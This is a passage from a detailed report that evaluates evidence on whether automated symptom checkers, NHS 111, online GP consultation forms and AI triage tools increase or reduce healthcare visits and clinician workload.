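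Most of the improvement therefore came after people had read the report and stated their second plan, when the app showed them the booking buttons. People may have preferred a same-day appointment with a primary care doctor to a wait for a specialist, whatever Ada had concluded about their symptoms. If so, CUF might have achieved much of the gain with a booking page alone. Cotte and colleagues did not record which buttons people pressed, and they accept that their results describe the advice and the booking options together.

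They still argue that the advice mattered. People whose plan was appropriate after reading the report had almost three times the odds of getting appropriate care, and they had stated that plan before seeing any booking options. But this does not show that the plans came from Ada, and whether Ada's own advice was appropriate did not significantly predict what people did. The advice may also have had a delayed effect, for example if someone still intended to see a specialist but remembered Ada's recommendation when a GP appointment appeared on the screen. A trial could test whether the advice mattered by giving some users the booking buttons without the assessment.

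The way the doctors judged may also have added to the gain, because they worked from notes of the visit that took place. If a primary care doctor had dealt with the problem, the notes might have made primary care look sufficient, whereas a planned specialist visit that never happened left no notes that could have shown it was needed.

### Who took part and who could be traced

To join ESSENCE, users had to share Ada's report with a CUF doctor. People who planned to stay at home had little reason to do so. Of everyone who completed the assessment in the app, 13.7% had planned home care beforehand, compared with 7.4% of those who enrolled.

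The app may have affected the two groups differently. In the wider group, the share planning home care rose to 16.9% after the assessment, while among participants it did not change. Ada may therefore have encouraged more self-care than the study could detect. However, only 4,812 people in the wider group reached the second question, so the percentages before and after the assessment do not describe the same people.

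The study was also more likely to trace people who sought care. Anyone who visited CUF appeared in its records automatically, but someone who recovered at home was traced only if they answered an email. Home care was probably more common among the 749 untraced participants, so its true share could be far above 6.8%. The data cannot show whether total visits rose or fell.

The people who ran the study also had an interest in the result. Six of the 11 authors work for Ada Health, including Cotte, who did the statistical analysis. Four work for CUF, which sells the appointments that the app offers. A CUF team independent of Ada checked the analysis, and a German government grant funded the study. These ties are a reason to rely on the tables where the discussion describes the results more favourably. They do not make the counts wrong, and the paper openly lists most of the weaknesses described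 here.

### How often users follow the advice

Studies usually find that between 57% and 67.5% of users do what a tool advises, according to *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*. The highest figure is for NHS 111 Online, compared with 88% for people who telephoned for advice. A person on the telephone can explain the advice and answer objections, which may account for part of the gap.

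Self-reported adherence is higher. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 28% of respondents who had received a recommendation said they always follow such advice, and 60% said they follow it most of the time. About four in five had been told to see a health professional. Many of them may already have been planning to do so, and people agree more easily with advice that matches their intentions.

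A high adherence rate therefore does not mean that a tool has much influence. If someone plans to see a GP, is advised to see one and goes, they count as following the advice, even though the tool changed nothing. At Reliant, 32% of patients had already planned the level of care that the software then recommended. Only people whose plans differ from the advice can affect the balance of visits in the break-even model.

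Gellert and colleagues report that when the software recommended more care than those patients at Reliant had planned, 96% sought it, but when it recommended less, only 54% complied. If users generally behave this way, a tool that recommends more care as often as it recommends less will still increase demand.

However, the paper reports that 5,475 patients had plans that differed from the advice and that 2,645 of them did not follow it. The tables that separate upward from downward advice include only about 940 people who did not follow it, so about 1,700 are missing. If most of the missing people had been advised to seek more care, the difference between 96% and 54% would largely disappear.

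People seem especially reluctant to follow advice to go to an emergency department. The scoping review found that they were often more inclined to try primary care or self-care first because they considered the advice excessive. Isabel's 14 out of 26 fits that pattern. At Reliant, however, 98 of 121 patients who had planned something less urgent followed advice to go to an emergency department. They were using their own clinic's portal and may have trusted it more than a free website.

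Users do not follow reassuring advice consistently either. The same review cites Verzantvoort and colleagues, who asked users of a triage app in the Netherlands whether they intended to follow its advice. Of those advised to contact their GP during office hours, 75% said yes, compared with 67% of those advised to care for themselves and 56% of those advised to wait and see how their symptoms developed. People may find it harder to do nothing than to make a call. These figures also measure intentions, which were a poor guide to what users did in ESSENCE.

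Research on chatbots is less advanced than research on symptom checkers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that experiments and surveys on chatbot advice largely measure what people intend to do. In some of those experiments, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. The adherence rates for symptom checkers may not apply to chatbots, whose users can argue with the advice or ask for a different answer.

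### When more visits are the aim

For some illnesses, the main problem is that people do not seek care. In Japan, about 30% of people newly diagnosed with HIV already have AIDS, the late stage of the infection. An earlier visit and a blood test could have allowed treatment to begin sooner, so more visits by people in this group would be a success.

In *Medical Consultation and HIV Testing After AI-Based Symptom Check* (2026), Taguchi, Hirahara and colleagues looked at this possibility using data from Ubie, a Japanese symptom checker with about 10 million monthly users. They selected sessions between October 2022 and December 2023 in which Ubie had suggested HIV or another sexually transmitted infection as a possible cause. Ubie asks people who return to its website whether they have seen a doctor since their last session. The researchers had answers for 424,893 sessions by 332,976 people.

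Users reported a medical consultation after 105,365 of these sessions, or about a quarter. They reported an HIV test after only 394, roughly one for every 267 consultations. Even when a doctor had diagnosed a sexually transmitted infection, only 280 of 3,037 cases included an HIV test. Users reported that 13 of those tests were positive, though some may have been false positives from a screening test.

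Ubie's influence on the consultations is uncertain. Among users suspected of having a sexually transmitted infection, the odds of seeing a doctor were 12% higher for those who opened an HIV information page and 41% higher for those who went on to a page about testing. But people who look for such pages are probably already more worried, and only 0.1% to 0.2% reached the testing page. Taguchi and colleagues did not record what users had planned before the session. They also excluded the 80% to 90% of users who never completed the follow-up questions, and had no comparison group. Some of the researchers work for Ubie and others for Gilead, which makes HIV drugs.

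In a separate questionnaire, 29% of 964 respondents who had not been tested said they had not intended to have an HIV test but now would. However, the researchers found no significant link between opening the information pages and having a test.

Part of the explanation is that some clinics don't offer an HIV test unless the patient asks. Taguchi and colleagues cite a survey of 11 Japanese clinics that treat sexually transmitted infections, in which six did not. Doctors may find it awkward to raise the subject, and some worry that insurers will refuse to pay. In urology departments, only three of 1,576 patients whom Ubie had flagged for a possible sexually transmitted infection reported an HIV test. A symptom checker that sends more people to such a department adds to its workload, but will lead to few HIV infections being found unless it also tells people to ask for the test.

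## What happened to urgent care services when automated triage was introduced

Monthly counts of ambulance call-outs, emergency department attendances and calls to advice lines include people who never open the triage tool, whereas studies that follow individual users leave them out. If the tool adds or prevents many visits across an area, these counts should change after it is introduced. To measure that change, researchers must estimate what the counts would have been without the tool.

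England has introduced automated triage for urgent care twice, both times using the NHS Pathways software described earlier. NHS 111 began as a telephone line in four pilot areas in 2010 and later replaced the older advice line, NHS Direct. Its call handlers, who are not clinicians, follow the software, and nurses take the harder cases. NHS 111 Online, which reached the whole country by the end of 2018, lets people use the software without a call handler.

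### How counts for a whole area can show an effect

Researchers usually study this with an interrupted time series. They estimate the trend and seasonal pattern from monthly counts before the launch, project both forward and compare the projection with what happened. A comparison area without the new service makes this more reliable, because national changes should show up there too.

In Lincolnshire, one of the pilot areas, calls to NHS Direct fell from an average of 3,660 a month to 2,655 after NHS 111 started, a drop of 27%. But calls to NHS Direct were falling nationally, and they fell by a similar amount in Norfolk, the comparison area. In *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites*, Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues (2012) estimated that NHS 111 reduced calls by about 4%, which was not statistically significant.

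Other reforms can distort the comparison. The researchers chose comparison areas whose health authorities planned no changes to urgent care, but some reorganised it anyway. A statistical model can adjust for known reforms, but Turner and colleagues still call the resulting noise a severe limitation.

Outside events can be even more misleading. *Changes in urgent and emergency care activity associated with COVID-19 lockdowns* (Shabuz, Bachmann and colleagues, 2024) found that emergency department attendances in part of eastern England were 10% lower during the lockdown period. Use of NHS 111 Online rose steeply in 2020, so anyone simply comparing that year with 2019 could have wrongly credited the website with the drop in attendances.

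Uneven uptake is another problem, because even a large effect on a few users is hard to see in an area's totals. In two of the pilot areas, more than 70% of residents had heard of NHS 111, but in the other two fewer than half had. The researchers therefore related changes in other services to the number of calls NHS 111 triaged each month, which they call the "dose". However, in a bad month for flu, more people call NHS 111 and more go to hospital, so the two numbers rise together even if neither affects the other. Comparison areas help with this, since flu reaches them as well.

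### The telephone pilots

The journal paper on the pilots, *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), covers three years in the four pilot areas and three comparison areas, with a total population of 3.6 million. NHS 111 triaged 277,163 calls in its first year. Planners expected the service to move people from ambulances and emergency departments to less urgent services. The table shows the estimated effect on each service across the four pilot areas.

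| Service | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to NHS Direct | −19.3% | −24.6% to −14.0% |
| Emergency department attendances | −0.1% | −3.8% to +3.7% |
| Walk-in centres, urgent care centres and out-of-hours GPs | +2.5% | −3.5% to +8.5% |
| Calls to the ambulance service | +0.3% | −3.1% to +3.7% |
| Ambulance incidents | +2.9% | +1.0% to +4.8% |

NHS 111 took over some of NHS Direct's work, but the expected move away from emergency care did not happen.

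News accounts differed on whether ambulance use rose, partly because the researchers measured it in two ways. The number of ambulance calls, which are requests to the ambulance service from 999 callers, health professionals or NHS 111, did not change, but the number of ambulance incidents, in which an ambulance is sent and arrives, rose by 2.9%. BMJ's headline, *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013), was based on the rise in incidents. Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers* described that rise too broadly, as an increase in "emergency activity". Incidents probably rose while calls did not because NHS 111 could send an ambulance without any further triage, whereas some 999 calls end without one.

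The rise was 24 extra ambulance incidents for every 1,000 calls that NHS 111 triaged. Of the callers NHS 111 referred to a service, 9% to 13% needed an ambulance, so most of those ambulances would probably have gone out anyway. According to the BMJ, the researchers estimated that an ambulance service attending 500,000 incidents a year would have 14,500 more.

That projection is uncertain because it depends heavily on Lincolnshire, where incidents rose by 4.8%. Changes in the other three areas ranged from a 2.0% fall to a 2.3% rise and were not statistically significant. Lincolnshire's ambulance data also had an unexplained dip in October 2010, so the researchers excluded every October from that area's analysis.

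If the rise was real, caution in the software may explain part of it. The researchers argue that a triage system for people without clinical training will inevitably err on the safe side. For the 2012 evaluation, a panel of five clinicians reviewed 54 calls, many chosen because something seemed to have gone wrong. The panel disagreed with the advice in eight calls, considering it too urgent in five and not urgent enough in three. In one of the calls judged too urgent, NHS 111 sent an ambulance to a child with a headache and vomiting whose GP had recently diagnosed migraine. The panel would have advised pain relief at home and a further review if the child did not improve.

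### Why total activity rose

The 2013 paper also reports that total activity in urgent and emergency care rose by 4.7% to 12% a month, depending on the area. The claim that NHS 111 created demand comes from this figure, but it is much weaker evidence than the table above. The figure compares each area only with its own past, so it includes any growth that would have happened anyway. It also counts an ambulance call and the ambulance's arrival as two contacts.

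Above all, the total includes calls to NHS 111. Contacts with the other services fell by about 7% in Luton and 1% in Durham and Darlington, and rose by about 4% in Nottingham and 3% in Lincolnshire. The total rose in all four areas because the new line received thousands of calls, even after the researchers allowed for those it had taken over from NHS Direct and out-of-hours GP services. The published percentages also seem to use the total after the launch as the base. With the total before the launch as the base, as is usual, the figures in the 2012 evaluation give increases of 4.9% to 13.6%.

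Contacts can rise without more people seeking care, because someone who used to go straight to a walk-in centre and now calls NHS 111 first makes two contacts instead of one. In a survey of residents, Turner and colleagues found no change in the share of people who had sought urgent care in the previous three weeks, or in the number of services they contacted for each problem. Most of the extra activity was therefore probably an extra step on the way to care. The researchers estimated that NHS 111 cost the four areas an additional £307,000 a month, with a 21% chance that it saved money overall.

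The largest gap in the monthly counts is daytime general practice, which accounted for about half of all urgent contacts in the residents' survey. Earlier research found that telephone triage can reduce GP visits. If NHS 111 did the same, the counts would have missed its main benefit. The survey suggested that daytime GP contacts fell in three of the four pilot areas, but the changes did not differ significantly from those in the comparison areas.

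NHS England, which runs the service, told Pulse that the pilots were too early and too small to support firm conclusions, and that NHS 111 had since changed. *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success*, a case study published after the national launch, concluded that the effect on other services was hard to assess. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* cites some studies in which NHS 111 seemed to increase the use of urgent care and others in which it may have prevented many unnecessary emergency visits.

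### NHS 111 Online and the telephone line

Janette Turner also led the main evaluation of the website, *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had no comparison areas because the NHS launched the website across England too quickly, and they could match telephone and online records in only 18 of 38 areas. For each area, they had at least two years of data before the launch and one year after it. They estimated how the monthly counts varied with the number of online contacts, allowing for a trend, the seasons and a one-off jump at the launch.

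The results are rate ratios, which show how many times higher or lower a count is when something else changes. The ratio for triaged telephone calls was 1.013 per 1,000 online contacts. An area that would otherwise have triaged 20,000 calls in a month would therefore be expected to triage 20,260 (20,000 × 1.013) if it had 1,000 more online contacts. If each of those contacts had replaced a call, the area would have triaged 19,000 calls, a ratio of 0.95.

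| What the researchers counted | Telephone or online | Rate ratio | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triaged calls | Telephone | 1.013 | 0.996–1.029 |
| All calls | Telephone | 1.008 | 0.992–1.025 |
| Ambulance sent or advised | Both | 1.067 | 1.035–1.100 |
| Advice to go to an emergency department or urgent treatment centre | Both | 1.050 | 1.010–1.092 |
| Advice to contact primary care | Both | 1.051 | 1.027–1.076 |
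| Advice that no service was needed | Both | 1.034 | 1.002–1.067 |
| Call-backs from a clinician | Both | 0.946 | 0.901–0.993 |

The margin of error for triaged calls includes 1, so the website had no clear effect on the telephone line's workload. Even at the lower end of that margin, the area with 20,000 calls would have had only 80 fewer calls for every 1,000 online contacts. On these figures, few people used the website instead of calling.

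However, this conclusion depends on how the researchers modelled the trend in calls. Their main model assumed steady growth. When they let the growth rate vary over time, the estimate for total calls changed to a fall of 3% to 4% per 1,000 online contacts. In an area with 20,000 calls, that would be 600 to 800 fewer, so most online contacts would have replaced a call. The margin of error included no effect, but an estimate that changes this much with the model is weak evidence against substitution. Even under the main model, triaged calls fell in four of the 18 areas.

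### More advice to seek care

For every 1,000 online contacts, ambulance advice rose by 6.7%, advice to go to an emergency department or urgent treatment centre by 5.0%, and advice to contact primary care by 5.1%. These counts combine telephone and online advice, so they rise whenever people use the website and the number of calls stays the same.

A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the increase in ambulance advice. Simpson, Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111*, give the numbers for each area in 2019. Out of every 1,000 online contacts, 144 ended with advice to call 999. In the average area, the telephone line sent or advised about 2,800 ambulances a month. Another 144 would be an increase of about 5%, well within the margin of error around 6.7%. The increase would be about 1% in the North East, where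 the telephone line is very busy, and about 19% in Milton Keynes, so an average percentage is a poor guide to the effect in any particular area.

The emergency department result is less certain than the ambulance result. With the more flexible trend, the ambulance result barely changed, but the emergency department and primary care results were no longer statistically significant, and the emergency department result changed direction. The analysis also had no comparison areas, so a wave of illness that sent more people to both the website and the telephone could have produced some of these increases.

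Call-backs from clinicians fell by 5.4%, which surprised the researchers because the website lets some users request one. People with minor problems may have found their answer online and not needed a nurse. But the researchers counted an online call-back only if two fields in the record agreed, so they may have missed some. Staff on the telephone line said they had noticed no change in their workload, although reassessing patients referred from the website took them longer.

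### Advice and attendance

All these figures count recommendations, not visits, as Turner and colleagues point out. Their survey suggests that many users did not go to the service the website recommended. Only 1% of online users said they had contacted the ambulance service in the following week, and 7% said they had visited an emergency department.

| Survey answers | Online | Telephone |
|---|---|---|
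| Satisfied with the service | 50% | 71% |
| Would recommend it | 57% | 69% |
| Contacted the ambulance service within 7 days | 1% | 9% |
| Visited an emergency department within 7 days | 7% | 33% |
| Contacted no health service within 7 days | 31% | 16% |

The online column is based on 3,728 people, or 0.7% of those invited, compared with a response rate of 12% to 13% for the telephone survey. People in hospital were probably less likely to complete a survey about a website.

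Online users were also younger than callers. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 61% of online users were aged 16 to 34 and 1% were 75 or older, compared with 31% and 14% of callers. The lower use of emergency care among online users therefore doesn't show that the website kept people away from hospital. Some of their reasons for choosing it suggest that it reached people who would not have called. Of the online users, 35% did not want to use the telephone service and 26% had not thought of doing so. Another 11% had tried to call but found the wait too long.

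Researchers have compared advice with attendance more directly for telephone callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites a study by Lewis and colleagues in which fewer than 70% of patients whom NHS 111 referred to an ambulance or an emergency department then attended an emergency department. Of those told to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of these patients had urgent needs, and 37% were admitted. Counting recommendations would therefore overstate how many patients attend after urgent advice and miss those who attend after being told to look after themselves.

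Users completed 661,987 NHS 111 Online sessions in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. About 10% ended with advice to get an ambulance, 11% with advice to seek emergency treatment, 43% with advice to use primary care and 8% with self-care advice.

### What the website would have to replace to save money

Turner and colleagues estimated that a telephone contact costs £68 more than an online one, including the care people use in the following week. A telephone service alone would cost £1,471 million a year. Running both services would cost £1,551 million if no telephone contacts moved online. They conclude that the website saves money only if at least 38% of telephone contacts move online.

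The report's totals suggest that this threshold is really a share of online contacts. They imply that a telephone contact costs about £107 and an online contact about £39. At that rate, the additional £80 million pays for about 2 million online contacts, which matches the number in 2019. Avoiding about 750,000 telephone contacts would save the same amount. That is about 37% of the online contacts but only about 5% of the telephone contacts, so the website could pay for itself with a much smaller shift away from the telephone than the report's wording implies.

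The main model suggests that the website fell well short of the 37% threshold. In the area with 20,000 calls, the most favourable estimate within the model's margin of error was 80 calls avoided per 1,000 online contacts, or 8%. The true threshold may also be higher than 37%, because most of the £68 gap comes from what survey respondents said about their later care, and some callers, such as an older person with chest pain, would need just as much hospital treatment if they had used the website.

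### Evidence from other services

Before the website's national launch, the evidence on symptom checkers gave the NHS little guidance on what to expect. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies published up to the spring of 2018. Eight reported on the use of services, and the reviewers rated their findings as inconsistent, meaning that fewer than three-quarters agreed on the direction of the effect.

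The trial of the Internet Doctor website by Little and colleagues, described earlier, was the strongest of the eight. In another, a pilot of an online consultation system in general practice, 18% of users said they had planned to book an appointment but decided against it. By contrast, students in one study were more inclined to seek treatment for an imagined illness if they had looked it up on Google or the health site WebMD.

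In 2017 NHS England tested four online tools in different regions and compared their advice with that of the telephone line. The tools recommended self-care slightly more often (18% vs 14%) and primary care less often (40% vs 60%). Users chose whether to go online or call, so the difference may reflect milder problems among online users rather than the tools.

The British company Babylon made one of those tools and reported that its app directed 40% of users to self-care, nearly three times the rate on the telephone line. But that figure included people who had only received an information leaflet. Without them, the share was 15.6%, almost the same as on the telephone line. Babylon had also used the higher rate to claim a saving of more than £10 per triage.

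A Dutch website in the review advised people to see a doctor in 85% of cases, including some that were suitable for self-care. When researchers later asked users what they had done, 20 of the 35 who replied had followed the advice. These results suggest that a nationally popular tool could send many people to a doctor unnecessarily, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many would go.

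Later publications have not filled this gap. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First*, an interview study from England, states that evidence of online and telephone triage redirecting patients from emergency departments is still far from definitive. Public health centres in Finland use two symptom checkers that rate the urgency of a request before a nurse decides what to do. *Health Care Professionals’ Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage* surveyed staff who work with them, but did not measure whether patients made more or fewer visits.

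### Fewer visits at American hospitals that used AI-drafted replies

Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026) reported a much larger effect in *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, which used 2023 data to compare 267 American hospitals that had adopted a language model with 747 that had not. They estimated that the model reduced hospital visits by 12.5% and lengthened the median time patients spent at the hospital by 12.2%. The model drafted clinicians' replies to patients who had already written to them, so it was not an AI triage tool, but it may have prevented visits by helping staff answer more quickly or more fully. The researchers compared how visits changed in the two groups, which removes fixed differences between them but assumes that visits would otherwise have followed the same trend in both. Hospitals that adopt such software early may also be expanding video appointments or changing how they handle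 messages, and either could reduce visits. Wu and colleagues checked their result with a second statistical method, but a 12.5% fall is very large for software that only drafts messages. They interpret the longer stays as a sign that patients with simple problems no longer came in, but staff shortages could also lengthen stays.

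## Online triage in general practice and the work it makes for clinicians

The monthly counts that researchers used to judge NHS 111 left out daytime general practice, where many patients now go through triage online. An online consultation system is a web form that patients use to send requests to their practice, where staff or software then sort them. Almost every form gives staff at least one task because the patient is already asking the practice for help, whereas someone who uses a symptom checker at home may never contact a clinician.

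### One request through a practice

The form a patient fills in depends on which online consultation system the practice has bought. Ge, Chappell and colleagues (2024) compared two designs in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*. The first has a short form on which patients tick whether the problem is new, can request a particular clinician, and briefly describe the problem in their own words. The second has a longer form with added multiple-choice questions, and uses an algorithm that flags urgent answers and may send the patient straight to NHS 111 or an emergency department.

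Staff then read the request and decide how to reply. They might text the patient to recommend a pharmacist, arrange for a GP to ring and ask about swallowing, or book an appointment. A text could take a couple of minutes and avoid the need for an appointment. But if the patient ends up seeing the GP, the practice has had to read a form on top of the work it would have done anyway.

Paule, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-facing online triage tools and clinician decision-making*, reviewed 14 studies of online triage forms, nine of them from the UK. Some of the studies reported that the forms saved clinicians time. Patients could ask about test results, repeat prescriptions and sick notes without an appointment. Photographs of skin problems helped clinicians decide faster, and administrative staff took over some of the replies.

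Eight of the 14 studies, however, described the form as an extra step. A clinician reads it, often has to phone or see the patient anyway, and then copies the information into the record. In three studies, patients sent a form and also contacted the practice another way about the same problem, so more than one clinician sometimes dealt with it. Three studies reported added demand, because patients used the form to raise problems they might not have brought to an ordinary appointment, in some cases because they had been too embarrassed or anxious to discuss them in person.

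Some patients also tailor their answers to get the result they want. Four studies reported that some patients learned which answers would get them an urgent appointment, and three reported that patients played down their symptoms, for example to avoid being told to call the emergency services. A practice that relies too heavily on the form will therefore misjudge how urgently some patients need to be seen.

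These counts of studies don't show how much time the forms saved or added. None of the 14 studies was designed to measure how clinicians make decisions. Half of them examined eConsult. Its maker pays half of Paule's doctoral studentship but had no part in the analysis.

Staff at Finnish health centres that sort requests with symptom checkers also described both benefits and problems. Of the 639 who answered the 2020 survey in *Health Care Professionals’ Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage*, 216 wrote comments. These included 75 mentions of work going more smoothly because staff had information in advance and 52 mentions of fewer phone calls. But staff also found some assessments inaccurate or unfocused, so they still had to ring patients with questions.

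### What telephone triage did to workload

Many studies of remote triage don't directly compare it with in-person care, according to the literature review *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care*. The best evidence comes from studies of an older method, in which a clinician phones patients before anyone books them an appointment.

The ESTEEM trial, reported by Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues (2014) in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice*, tested telephone triage between 2011 and 2013. The researchers randomly assigned 42 UK practices to one of three ways of dealing with patients who rang for a same-day GP appointment: a GP rang the patient back, a nurse rang back using decision software, or the practice carried on as usual. They then used the records of 16,211 patients to count every contact over the next 28 days, including the triage call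 itself.

| Average per patient over 28 days | Usual care | GP triage | Nurse triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Triage calls | – | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Other contacts | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Cost | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |

Contacts rose by 33% with GP triage and 48% with nurse triage, after adjustment for differences between practices and patients. The two middle rows, calculated from the number of patients who received a triage call, suggest why. GP triage added almost one call per patient but removed only about one other contact for every five patients. Nurse triage added nearly as many calls and removed no other contacts overall.

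Only 21% of patients who spoke to a GP by phone, and 8% of those who spoke to a nurse, had no further contact in the next four weeks. With usual care, about half of patients needed just one contact.

GP triage cut face-to-face GP consultations by 39%, but the cost of the doctors' time barely changed because they used the saved time for phone calls. Nurse triage shifted work from doctors to nurses. It cut the cost of GP contacts by about £9 per patient, but the nurses' calls and extra appointments cost almost the same amount. A practice short of doctors but not nurses might still find this worthwhile. Patients offered triage were no more likely to seek care elsewhere, and about 3% of each group attended an emergency department.

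Some practices went further and adopted a "telephone first" approach, in which every patient who wants to see a GP must first speak to one by phone. Two companies sold support to practices making the change, and NHS England repeated the claim that practices using the approach had 20% lower use of emergency departments. The National Institute for Health Research, a public funder, then commissioned an independent evaluation, which Newbould, Abel and colleagues (2017) reported in *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice*.

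In the 59 practices with workload data, daily face-to-face consultations fell from 13.0 to 9.3 per 1,000 patients, while telephone consultations rose from 3.0 to 12.2, or about five extra calls for every two fewer visits. After adjustment for existing trends, total consultations rose by 28%. Because phone calls are shorter than visits, the time GPs spent consulting rose by only about 8%, with a margin of error from a 1% fall to a 17% rise.

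The average covers estimated changes in consulting time that ranged from a fall of about a third in some practices to a rise of nearly 80% in others, so a company could truthfully advertise a practice whose workload had dropped. The workload figures also have no comparison group. The hospital figures, which have one, show a 2% rise in admissions and no immediate change in emergency department attendances, though attendances then grew slightly more slowly than elsewhere.

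The clearest benefit was shorter waits. Patients' ratings of how long they waited to see or speak to someone improved by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Doctors' workload did not fall on average.

### Why fewer visits can mean more work

*The Impact of Digital-First Consultations on Workload in General Practice* (Salisbury, Murphy and Duncan, 2020) uses a model to estimate what would happen if most patients had to start online. It compares this with a conventional practice, where 86% of consultations are face to face and last nine minutes, and 14% are by phone and last five minutes.

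In the online version, 90% of the usual requests arrive by form, and a GP spends four minutes on each one. One in ten forms comes from someone who would not otherwise have asked for a consultation. The GP settles 30% of the forms without speaking to the patient. Of the rest, 46% lead to a phone call and 54% to a visit. If 48% of phone calls also lead to a visit, as in the model's telephone scenario, these assumptions give the following results for every 100 requests that a conventional practice would receive:

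| | Conventional practice | Online first |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | – | 100 (400 minutes) |
| Phone calls | 14 (70 minutes) | 32 (161 minutes) |
| Face-to-face visits | 93 (834 minutes) | 63 (569 minutes) |
| Total GP time | 904 minutes | 1,130 minutes |

With online triage, visits fall by almost a third, but Salisbury and colleagues report that GP time rises by 25%. They estimate that workload would rise by 3% if patients started with a phone call and by 31% with a video call.

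The results depend heavily on the share of forms that come from people who would not otherwise have asked for help. Salisbury and colleagues assumed 10% because they found little firm evidence. With no added demand, GP time would rise by about 13% instead of 25%. The results also depend heavily on the share of forms that a GP can settle online. The 30% comes from a British study, whereas eConsult claims about 70%. At 70%, GP time would fall by about 15%, even with the added demand.

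Salisbury and colleagues warn that a high rate of online completion can be misleading. Someone who would have ignored a mild sore throat may send a form because it is easy, and a GP can settle that request with one message. This raises the practice's completion rate but adds to the GP's work. They estimate that an online system reduces GP workload only if about half of requests need no more than one online contact and fewer than 4% of forms represent new demand.

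The model covers only GPs, so it leaves out receptionists who sort forms and nurses or pharmacists who see patients instead. Sending patients to nurses or pharmacists could free GPs' time without reducing the total work. The model's estimates also predate today's AI tools, which might shorten the four minutes or resolve more requests.

### The design of the system

The comparison by Ge and colleagues suggests that results from one online system may not apply to another. They used 287,194 responses to a 2022 national survey of patients at 2,593 English practices. Practices using a short form were encouraged to enter telephone and in-person requests into the same system, so that staff sorted all requests in one queue. Practices using a longer form varied in how they handled requests, and some handled online ones separately.

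The odds ratios in the table compare practices that received many online requests with practices that received few through the same system. A ratio above 1 means patients at the high-use practices were more likely to give the answer in the left-hand column. The margin of error is in brackets.

| Patients' answer | Longer form, varied handling | Short form, single queue |
|---|---|---|
| Good overall experience | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 1.23 (1.13–1.32) |
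| Good experience of making an appointment | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) | 1.31 (1.23–1.40) |
| Able to see or speak to preferred GP | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 1.28 (1.20–1.37) |
| Tried self-care or sought advice first | 1.28 (1.25–1.31) | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) |

The paper's summary describes the odds ratio of 0.80 as patients being 19.8% less likely to report a good overall experience, but 19.8% is the reduction in the odds, not the probability. Nationally, 72.4% of patients reported a good experience, and an odds ratio of 0.80 would lower that to about 68%, a drop of between four and five percentage points.

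The two systems differed in their forms and in how practices used them, so the survey can't show which difference mattered more. Patients' comments suggest that how practices use a system does matter. *Patient experiences of an online consultation system* drew on 25 interviews and more than 21,000 written comments from users of a form called Patchs. Patients valued its speed and flexibility, but many comments expressed frustration with practices that did not use it as patients expected.

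The survey also measured patients' experience, not practices' workload. Only 79 practices used the short form heavily, and they had older patients and were more often rural than average. The researchers adjusted for these differences and for each practice's earlier scores, but practices that adopt a single queue may also be better organised in other ways. The researchers worked for the Health Foundation, a health think tank, and NHS England, which promotes the single-queue approach.

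The last row of the table shows that patients at practices that relied heavily on the longer form were more likely to have tried self-care before trying to get an appointment. It doesn't show whether this lowered demand, because the survey question doesn't cover how many then decided they no longer needed an appointment.

### Open forms and the NHS App

Since October 2025, the national contract has required practices in England to accept online requests throughout their working hours. This makes access fairer for people who can't ring at 8 a.m., but practices can no longer limit their work by closing the online form when they have more requests than staff can handle that day.

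The doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), has been in formal dispute with the government since ministers imposed a new contract in April 2026. Practices began collective action a month later by ending agreements to share patient data, according to *Extra £50 per patient would 'regain' ground lost to inflation* (Pye, 2026). The BMA postponed plans to escalate when talks resumed in September. The dispute is about funding as well as workload. The union wants another £50 per patient and clarity on how to turn "unsafe demand into manageable care for our patients".

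The government plans to meet rising demand with more automation. It has pledged that the NHS App will be "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App*. *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion* reports that three in four people in England already have the app and 27% of the population use it each month. A triage tool in the app could therefore reach far more people than any single practice's form.

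According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026), an AI triage tool will reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all NHS App users by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways. The tool adapts its questions to each answer, then either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or emergency department, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes more human involvement, with a clinician reviewing the software's summary before the patient gets a call or text message. How much work the tool saves will depend largely on how often it sends people elsewhere without a clinician's review.

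The case for the AI triage tool rests on a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. NHS England, which is paying for the rollout, reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. According to Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England has not said how many patients used the tool, whether requests moved online instead, or whether the practice had less work overall.

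Those details could reverse the meaning of the result. Suppose 100 people used to queue each morning, and now 71 queue while 40 use the app. The queue is 29% shorter, but the practice handles 111 requests instead of 100. The shorter queue would still help people who can only use the phone.

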